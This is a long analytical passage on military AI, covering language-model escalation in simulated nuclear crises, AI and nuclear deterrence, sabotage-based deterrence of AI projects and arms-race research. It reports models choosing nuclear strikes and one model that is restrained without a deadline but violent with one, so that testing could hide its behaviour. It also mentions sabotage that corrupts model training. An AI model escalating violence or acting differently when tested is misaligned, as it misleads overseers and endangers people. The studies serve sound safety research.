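### Language models in simulated crises

If commanders ask language models for advice, the models' tendencies could also escalate a conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Eight invented nations, all run by the same model, then interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

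All five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training) escalated at times, often suddenly and even in the neutral scenario. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

The experiment had no human players, so it could not show that people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a US-China crisis. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. The simulated discussions lacked real interaction, and telling the models about players' backgrounds did not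 make them reproduce the differences between people.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Sometimes a random accident replaced one side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side was told it was an accident.

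At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or went further, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

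GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, usually because it showed restraint. With a deadline, it became far more violent and won 75% of its games, so a safety test without one would have made it look harmless. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, and other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.

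Later work has studied similar questions without repeating Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put every version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, though some chose to threaten it in more than 20%.

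In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and told them that their leaders expected to win. Five of the models launched a nuclear strike in most runs of every version. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to reason only in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%.

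GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, and its results differ enormously:

| What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Long crisis game, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Long crisis game with a deadline | Every game |
| One move against a defenceless opponent, in English | Every run |
| Multiple-choice questions about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the set-up, such as the accidents, the pressure to win and opponents who were also escalating.

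### Do these games predict advice to real commanders?

These studies don't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real commander. In Payne's games, the models played invented leaders, some described in their briefings as unpredictable, and the games rewarded winning. A staff officer is more likely to ask for three options and their drawbacks than to hand over the decision. The officer's system may also have its own instructions and access to secret documents, which could make its advice better or worse. Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers to a sample of questions, and the models did so in 19% of their answers on escalation. Across all subjects, the answers they gave instead mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

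The games are still informative despite these limitations, because the instability seen in them would matter in a headquarters too. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one confident answer and can't tell from it whether a colleague asking the same question would get a different one.

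Consistency doesn't show that a model is safe, either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and experts might disagree with each other just as much. But a military can check for instability before it deploys a model by repeating questions and varying their deadline, language and order of options. This would take days of computing, so a 30-day deployment target leaves time for it if somebody is assigned to do it.

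### Is speed itself to blame?

Abou-Elias and Hartung, who are critics of the January 2026 memorandum, argue in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the department judges success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by how reliable the AI is. Hegseth did also ask for measurements of mission impact.

Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of many old rules but criticise the lack of support for assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. Meanwhile, the number of authorised suppliers of frontier models on the department's most secret networks had risen from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff to evaluate the models.

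Skipping tests also removes information that users need. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when told it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true. If a board has waived the tests, careful officers lose their best guide to how much to trust the system. Kane and Chaudhry expect many to stop using such systems, in which case faster adoption would bring no benefit.

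Supporters of faster adoption can reply that real users find faults that laboratories miss, and for common office tools they are right. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 cases would miss it about 90% of the time, while a chatbot with a million users would probably run into it within a day and do little harm. With a targeting system, however, a military may discover the fault by bombing the wrong building. Early use is therefore a good way to find errors only when they are visible and do little harm, not when they kill people or only the enemy sees them. Exercises can extend this approach to some dangerous systems.

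Another argument for fast adoption is that AI makes strikes more precise, so delay leads to more civilian deaths. This may be right, since software can check every proposed target against a list of hospitals and schools without getting tired. But claims of precision have been exaggerated before. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall that the Pentagon and its contractors claimed one laser-guided bomb per target in the 1991 Gulf War. Congress's auditors found that each destroyed target had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. Greater accuracy also doesn't protect people in a building that somebody has misidentified.

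The risk depends largely on how a force uses the time that AI saves. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since brought American targeting up to 5,000 targets in a day. A cell of 20 people, the number the army used in its exercises, would have less than three minutes per target if everyone worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing else. About 70 people could give each target ten minutes, and the force would still keep most of its staff savings. A commander who cuts the staff to the minimum uses all the saved time to work faster, and should expect more errors to get through.

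A state can make that choice, and restore its tests, without its rival's agreement. It has much less control over how quickly its systems and the rival's react to each other. If it alone adds a pause for human judgement, it reduces both sides' risk of a runaway exchange but risks being struck during the pause.

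## How does military AI affect nuclear deterrence?

A pause for human judgement is most dangerous when an enemy could use it to destroy a state's ability to retaliate. For decades, nuclear powers have tried to prevent this by keeping missiles in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos, so that enough would survive an attack to strike back. Whether such a state is safer with or without frontier AI depends heavily on whether AI makes those missiles less likely to survive.

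### What a secure arsenal protects

Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do its worst to the enemy's civilians. Now a nuclear-armed state can destroy its opponent's cities even while losing on the battlefield. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that such a state would therefore remain dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-guided drones.

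Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this has neither made an invasion feasible nor persuaded the Kim family to stop building weapons. By the same reasoning, a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. But nuclear weapons may not be the only reason North Korea has avoided invasion, since nobody had invaded it in the five decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had China as an ally and, as Fearon notes, Seoul is close enough for it to bombard with ordinary missiles.

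This protection mainly covers a state's vital interests. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. A government will accept a very high risk to defend its capital, but may not do so for a strip of border or a distant partner. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield could seize such territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

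A nuclear power that lags in military AI risks losing influence, partners and marginal territory rather than its independence. A state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally has no nuclear deterrent to protect its independence, so Ukraine, for example, could not have safely done without drones.

Some advocates of racing think even a large nuclear arsenal would not be enough to deter an attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would give a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If he is right, a state that falls far enough behind in AI could be completely defeated.

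### Finding launchers and submarines

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. In a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was making such attacks easier. States had traditionally protected their missiles by hardening or hiding them. More accurate weapons had made hardening less effective, and better sensors and data processing were making hidden missiles easier to find.

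Lieber and Press wrote before today's frontier models, but AI fits the trend they described. Satellites, radars and listening posts collect far more data than analysts can study, and software that sifts it could narrow the search for a missile truck. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might pinpoint mobile launchers and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide.

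Fearon replies that finding some of the weapons is not enough, because the attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that the attacker could never rehearse together. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the problem even harder.

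Simple arithmetic shows how hard the task is. Suppose the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would miss five out of 100 on average, and each of those could carry a missile with several warheads. Small arsenals are far more vulnerable. Better tracking would probably threaten North Korea long before it threatened Russia, although Fearon uses North Korea to show how secure nuclear weapons make a state. The table also assumes that the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is independent of the others. If a single breakthrough exposed every launcher at once, destroying them all would be more likely than the table suggests.

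Lieber and Press argue that arsenals are becoming easier to attack, and Fearon argues that no attacker could be sure of destroying a large one. These claims can both be true. Fearon accepts that AI might reduce the damage an attacker could expect from retaliation. The remaining dispute is whether any leader would risk an attack if retaliation were likely to destroy two cities instead of twenty. Fearon guesses that very few would, and no historical case tests this directly.

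Fearon also expects the threatened state to respond. It could build more decoys or, if the oceans became transparent, move its submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. Some of his other suggestions are alarming, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into the rival's country in advance. Those bombs would be hard to guard, and the rival might start a war if it discovered one. He warns that an arms race to restore secure retaliation would also be dangerous. Countermeasures also take time, and a navy that learns its submarines are visible can't replace them within a year.

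### Missile defence and command networks

A missile defence becomes much more useful after a first strike, when fewer missiles are left to stop. A defence that stops 80% of incoming missiles has almost no chance of stopping all of a 100-missile attack. If the five survivors in the earlier example carry one warhead each, it stops all five about a third of the time. A state can therefore reasonably fear a rival's imperfect defence if the rival is also getting better at finding launchers.

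Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. An opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver warheads without missiles. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances by itself, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences. If so, the United States gained less security from them than it hoped and now faces another kind of weapon.

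A cyberattack on the command system could also disarm a state by stopping the order to fire from reaching its missiles, and one intrusion might affect many launchers at once. Fearon answers that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect nuclear networks from others more thoroughly and give crews printed code tables. They could even program missiles in advance to need no contact after launch, though he admits this would be dangerous.

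The strongest nuclear argument for adopting frontier AI is that it could help defend nuclear command networks. NSA officials wanted Mythos to find and repair flaws in the Pentagon's networks, and a flaw in nuclear command would be far more dangerous. A model can do this work without having any part in a decision to launch. It should work only on copies of the software, because an agent that exceeded its instructions inside the live network could cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

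Fearon suggests that cyber weapons could make war slightly less likely, because a commander who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems will hesitate to begin a complicated attack. But a leader who has the same suspicion and thinks an attack is coming may want to fire while his communication links still work.

### When a state believes it is vulnerable

A state can act as if its nuclear forces were vulnerable even when they are not. Suppose its generals wrongly believe that a rival's AI can track their missile trucks. In a crisis, they send the trucks out of their bases, let local commanders fire if those commanders lose contact with the capital, and plan to launch as soon as radar shows incoming missiles. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Once officers have detected it and checked the warning, a president may have only a few minutes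 to decide whether to launch.

Each of these steps makes retaliation after a real attack more certain, but it also makes a false alarm more likely to lead to war. A rival that sees the trucks moving may conclude that an attack is coming. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger." Fearon thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause a nuclear war than a planned first strike is.

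The rival can't easily reassure a worried state, because it can't prove that it lacks a piece of software and may have boasted about its AI to win votes for a budget. The more dependable remedy is for the worried state to have weapons that it trusts to survive an attack. A government with submarines safely at sea can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

### Kreps's case for moving faster

In the same RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make nuclear powers safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when each state knows that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close its rival is, and so tends to assume the worst. A quicker and more visible transition would shorten that period. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises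 over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, as a forecasting tool that could predict how a rival might interpret a blockade or what effects sanctions might have. Governments would build their own systems but agree on common ways of testing them, and rivals whose forecasts were similar would be less likely to misread each other.

Fearon's essay contains a good reason to doubt this. Forecasts of nuclear crises, like warning systems, can be tested against few real cases, so leaders may not be able to tell whether the AI is improving their judgement or misleading them. Language models have also been unstable in simulated nuclear crises, which strengthens that doubt, at least for current systems.

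Most of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, which a state can offer however fast it develops military AI. Americans stopped fearing a Soviet missile lead when satellites and other intelligence gave Washington a better count of Soviet missiles, which a faster American missile programme could not have provided. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to observe their rivals' test results and how much computing power they use. She recognises that a state that reveals these things could suffer if its rival hides them. Without openness, a faster race would give each side less time to correct its mistakes about the other.

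### AI in nuclear command

AI could help detect an attack, advise leaders on a response, or take part in the launch. These uses carry different dangers, and a promise that a person will make the final decision covers only the launch.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. AI might have recognised the reflections, but it might also have lacked Petrov's reason for doubting the report.

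Even a very good warning system is hard to rely on, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a tense day is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9%. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, that chance rises to about 50%. Half the alarms would still be false, and officers who had seen fewer false alarms might be readier to believe the next one. AI is therefore safest as an additional check alongside independent sensors.

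AI advice can distort a decision even when a person still makes it. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's view that software built to treat opponents as rational actors could have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the officials avoided. They add that an enemy might manipulate the system. A leader who has five minutes to decide and is given one recommended option can legally refuse it, but has little basis for doing so.

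A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want to automate part of its nuclear launch process. The Soviet Union did this in the 1980s with Perimeter, the "dead hand" system. Former Soviet officers later said that the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

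Perimeter was meant to be stabilising, because a leader sure of retaliation did not have to fire at the first alarm. But it relied on sensors to recognise a nuclear attack correctly, and the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could do little to deter anyone. Britain seeks the same assurance without sensors. Each prime minister writes sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government.

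On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it, and it did not cover Russia or any other nuclear power. It also left both countries free to use AI for warning and advice, so a person who approved every AI recommendation would still meet its wording.

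A state whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack gives up very little by promising to keep humans in control of them, because it does not need to respond within seconds. It would be wise to keep that promise even if its rival did not. A state that doubts its weapons would survive has more reason to break the promise, so helping a rival feel secure may do more to preserve human control than a stronger statement would.

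### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal for deterring a state from using AI to dominate other states. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if one state tried to build superintelligence to gain dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a model's training, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Because states would expect this response, none should think the attempt worthwhile.

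*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the leading AI powers are already in this position, and it proposes measures to keep it stable. States would say in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), describes the threatened response as "preventive sabotage". Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to decide that a rival's research has gone too far and then strike first. The proposal can work only if states can detect a dangerous project, stop it, and keep the resulting fight under control.

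A state can't credibly threaten to sabotage an AI project it can't yet detect. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines one trigger for sabotage that Hendrycks suggested: thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks expects such an effort to take months and to be visible. Abecassis objects that it might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a developer could approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A model trained for ordinary programming may also become good at AI research without anyone intending it. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to win them by threatening sabotage, which already requires detection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also finds reliable observation harder than the proposal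 assumes.

**Ability to sabotage.** Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, which would make it harder to disable. In the war games he has seen, a small sample, sabotage slowed both sides' projects without stopping either. Karl Mueller's essay in the RAND collection suggests that AI projects are nonetheless hard to defend, because they depend on chips, electricity, software and people, and an attacker can choose whichever is least protected. Both could be right if sabotage can easily delay a project but seldom end it. The threat of a delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for world dominance.

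If limited sabotage only delays a rival's AI project, the state threatening it must be ready to escalate. Bombing data centres inside China or the United States would mean attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The secure arsenals that make it tolerable to lag in AI therefore also make this threat hard to believe. The threat would be more believable if the project seemed about to make those arsenals vulnerable, but the target would then have the most to gain by finishing quickly. Mueller notes that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to blame. The target might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage by a rival.

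In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that a preventive attack is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. This is a problem for advocates of winning the race, because it places much of the danger after the victory. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then steal or copy the results, in which case sabotage would work against China's interests.

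*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by arguing that a superpower would not stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. The paper argues that states would be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would set rules for such sabotage. This is the best argument for discussing thresholds and keeping data centres away from cities, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would deter anyone.

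Other proposals try to make it matter less which state succeeds first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI, much as a secure arsenal withstands a first strike. A state could begin preparing without knowing how close its rival was to success. Abecassis would keep the threats but have them triggered much earlier, by advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see. That would delay some of AI's benefits for everyone.

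The threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe applies only to bids for dominance. They say that AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command are increasingly essential to military strength.

### Adoption, abstention or parity?

A state can maintain nuclear deterrence if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack and it can reliably order their use. It does not need to match its rivals in AI, just as North Korea does not need as many warheads as the United States. It can therefore take longer to test its targeting software and autonomous weapons without risking conquest, although the delay may put it at a disadvantage in a smaller war or in the defence of an ally.

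A nuclear-armed state has much less room to delay in protecting its arsenal than elsewhere. Deterrence is a reason to adopt AI that can find flaws in command networks, expose attempts to track launchers and make decoys more convincing. It is also a reason to abstain from automated launch, even if other states do not, because a state with secure forces gains little from the extra speed and risks an irreversible mistake.

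AI for tracking a rival's nuclear forces is the hardest case, because it could save lives if a war began but also make that war more likely. Restraint is the better choice against a large and varied arsenal, because the chance of destroying every weapon stays small until tracking is almost perfect, and the rival may prepare its forces to launch at short notice long before then. Against a small arsenal, tracking has a greater military benefit but also gives the rival a stronger reason to fire early.

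## Do arms races lead to war?

A state that strengthens its forces may frighten a rival into attacking or persuade it that an attack would fail. Political scientists have tried to find out which happens more often by comparing how many disputes between states since 1816 became wars when there had been an arms race beforehand and when there had not.

### From 82% to about a quarter

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) began the debate, and Scharre took his strict definition of an arms race from it. The article covers 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that an arms race is at least an early warning that a dispute may escalate, and may well help cause the escalation.

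To measure a race, he fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending over time and used it to calculate how fast that spending was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two growth rates to get an index, which he meant to be high only when both powers' spending was growing quickly at the same time. If both were growing at 10% a year, the index would be 100. If one grew at 10% and the other at 1%, it would be 10.

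In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), a reply to Wallace's paper of the same main title, Diehl tried to repeat Wallace's study but could not, because Wallace had not published his index values. Multiplying the two sides' growth rates also doesn't reliably distinguish an arms race from a build-up by one side, since rates of 50% and 2% give the same product as two rates of 10%.

The most damaging objection was that most of the 23 cases came from the two world wars. Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so a war of three states against two could appear as six wars. He also counted the Soviet Union's clash with Japan in 1945 as a new case, although the Second World War was already under way. If, for illustration, 18 of the 23 pairs came from the world wars, counting each world war once would leave 7 wars after 12 races, or 58% instead of 82%.

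Diehl's own test covered 86 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Three of the 13 that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of the other 73. If arms races made no difference, about two of the 13 would be expected to become wars. The difference is only about one war, which could easily be chance.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the question by pairing different measures of an arms race with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, including one that applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes between major states.

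| Study | Disputes after a race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagreed about whether arms races were linked to war, but in both of their datasets about a quarter of the disputes that followed a race became wars. Diehl had too few races to tell a real difference from chance. In Sample's larger dataset, a gap as wide as the one she found would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 if races made no difference. That calculation treats disputes as independent, but disputes between pairs of states in the same world war are not. However, she found that removing the disputed world-war pairs changed the results little.

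Sample also noticed that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had classed as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. A count that stops at the end of each dispute may therefore understate the danger. Still, most disputes that followed a race did not become wars. A government that treats war as the normal result of a race is relying on Wallace's figure, which later research does not support.

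### Major powers after 1945

Sample's next study, *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998), compared disputes that were alike in other respects, including the issue at stake, how often the two sides had clashed before, the balance of power between them and the burden of military spending on each. Disputes that followed a build-up on both sides were still more likely to become wars.

In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample extended the research to smaller states and found that mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others under nearly all conditions.

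After the Second World War, she found no pattern of escalation among major states. This matters for the United States and China because the strongest evidence that arms races between great powers end in war comes from before 1945. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but the spending data can't separate their effect from that of other changes, such as new alliances. Major powers have also fought each other so rarely since 1945 that a real effect could go unnoticed. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that the next race would be safe.

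### Races that prevent disputes

All these counts start with disputes, so they omit any arms race that deterred a rival so well that no dispute occurred.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. In it, 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. Racing scares most rivals out of confrontation, so only 20 of the racing pairs have a dispute, and 5 of those become wars. Among the other pairs, 60 have a dispute and 6 go to war. Someone who looked only at disputes would find that 25% became wars after a race and 10% without one, and would conclude that races are dangerous. But 5% of all racing pairs go to war, compared with 6% of the others, so racing makes war slightly less likely.

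Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tried to remove this flaw by identifying arms races from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They studied races between strategic rivals, meaning states that regard each other as threatening competitors. They could then test whether rivals in an arms race had fewer disputes, as deterrence theory would predict.

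States in arms races had more wars than states that were not. This is the best statistical evidence against the claim that arms races keep the peace, but it describes an average, so some of the races may still have prevented a war.

### Do states arm because they expect war?

A government that expects to be attacked will buy weapons. If the attack comes, the records will show an arms race followed by a war, even if the weapons did nothing to cause it.

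Suppose 100 pairs of states are hostile and 100 are calm. Hostile pairs have a 40% chance of war and calm pairs a 5% chance, whether or not they arm. If 80 of the hostile pairs arm but only 20 of the calm ones do, the 100 pairs that arm will have about 33 wars and the 100 that don't will have about 12. The pairs that arm go to war nearly three times as often, which is close to the threefold difference in Sample's table, even though arming has no effect in this example.

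Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing pairs of states that are equally hostile. Sample's controls for past disputes partly do this. Gibler and colleagues modelled the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes, in case hostility was causing both the arming and the fighting, and still found a link between arms races and war. But such methods can only adjust for what researchers can measure. If a general staff secretly learned that its neighbour was planning an invasion, its fear would show up in the data only as higher spending.

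Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers needed to work out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. The link is direct if arming itself makes leaders readier to fight. It is indirect if arming causes something else that leads to war, such as a hostile alliance. It is spurious if a quarrel over territory causes both the arming and the war, in which case cutting weapons without settling the quarrel would not make war less likely.

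Motives also decide whether a build-up counts as a race. Two neighbours may both increase their military spending, one because it fears the other and the second because it is fighting rebels at home. Nioutsikos writes that research on Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because motives are so difficult to capture. He proposes first dividing the two countries' history into periods according to how intense their rivalry was, so that researchers don't mistake ordinary spending in one period for a race.

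### Provocation and weakness

There are two competing explanations for this record. In the spiral account, a security dilemma can end in war. One state arms, its rival arms in response, and the first state takes this as proof of hostile intent. At home, the build-up strengthens politicians who favour confrontation, and compromise starts to look like surrender. War can follow even though neither side wanted to conquer the other.

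In the deterrence account, the danger comes from a state that wants something its neighbour has and will take it by force if it expects to lose little. Arming increases the losses that state can expect. If the neighbour holds back instead, an attack becomes less risky, and the aggressor may also read the restraint as weakness.

Supporters of the spiral account usually point to the naval race before 1914, and supporters of deterrence to the 1930s, when Britain and France supposedly did too little against Hitler. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* argues that both lessons are too simple. Hitler hoped to gain military supremacy while Britain and France stood still, but they responded to German rearmament in 1935 and 1936 by strengthening their own forces, hoping to deter him and make him negotiate. This denied him easy supremacy but did not deter him.

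*Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) presents a mathematical model in which an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and the absence of a race can sometimes lead to violence. In the model, two states that both want peace will avoid war if each has complete information about the other, but they may fight if they are uncertain about each other.

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) argues that which account is likely to be right depends on whether the opponent is insecure or greedy. An insecure state arms because it feels threatened, whereas a greedy state wants to expand even when it is safe. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he writes that if China and Russia are greedy, the standard advice is for the United States to build up its military advantages and show resolve. If they are insecure, the same policy could make them more dangerous, and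 the United States has to take the security dilemma into account.

A state can be both greedy and afraid. If China wants Taiwan but also fears American power, new American weapons might discourage an invasion while convincing Beijing that it must arm faster. The best weapons against such an opponent are those it can recognise as defensive, which is Jervis's condition. If the opponent can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, some restraint may help signal that a state isn't greedy, because a greedy state would have to give up a lot to imitate it.

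Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, adds a second distinction, between rational and suboptimal arming. Arming is rational if it is the best way for a state to protect itself in its situation. A rational race may still end in war, but the state would have been worse off without the weapons, so the danger comes from the situation. Arming is suboptimal if the state had a better option, for example because an arms industry or an ambitious branch of the military pushed it to buy too much. Glaser argues that suboptimal races make war needlessly likely.

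A review by Thomas Pankratz for the Austrian Ministry of Defence lists Glaser's cases, which include the German navy before the First World War, the German army from 1912, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. Glaser judged nearly all of them suboptimal. Pankratz found the reasoning sound but doubted that cases of evenly matched great powers could guide policy today or offer any lesson for small states. Hindsight may also have distorted Glaser's judgments, since a build-up that ended in disaster looks like a mistake even if the government had good reason for it at the time.

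Under Glaser's test, the question for military AI is whether a particular system is the best response to a particular threat, not whether there is a race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) made this point about claims of an AI race with China. It accepted that China and Russia were real threats, but warned policymakers against making poor arms decisions because of what an adversary was said to have. Software that repairs a state's own networks easily passes the test, because it protects against a greedy rival while giving an insecure one little to fear.

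### What spending data can show about AI

The statistical studies measure total military budgets, which a large change in military AI may barely affect. By MeriTalk's narrower count, AI and joint command and control make up about 4% of the Pentagon's request for 2027. If the Pentagon doubled that amount and changed nothing else, its budget would grow by about 4%, a rate Wallace considered normal. Company spending on developing frontier models doesn't appear in defence budgets.

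Researchers can just as easily mistake a general military build-up for an AI arms race. The requested 42% increase in the total American military budget would look like one side of an arms race even if none of the money went to AI. If a war followed, a researcher could not tell from the total whether AI, ships or missiles had contributed to it. Budgets also don't show whether a state has adopted AI, since an army can buy targeting software and leave it in a test centre.

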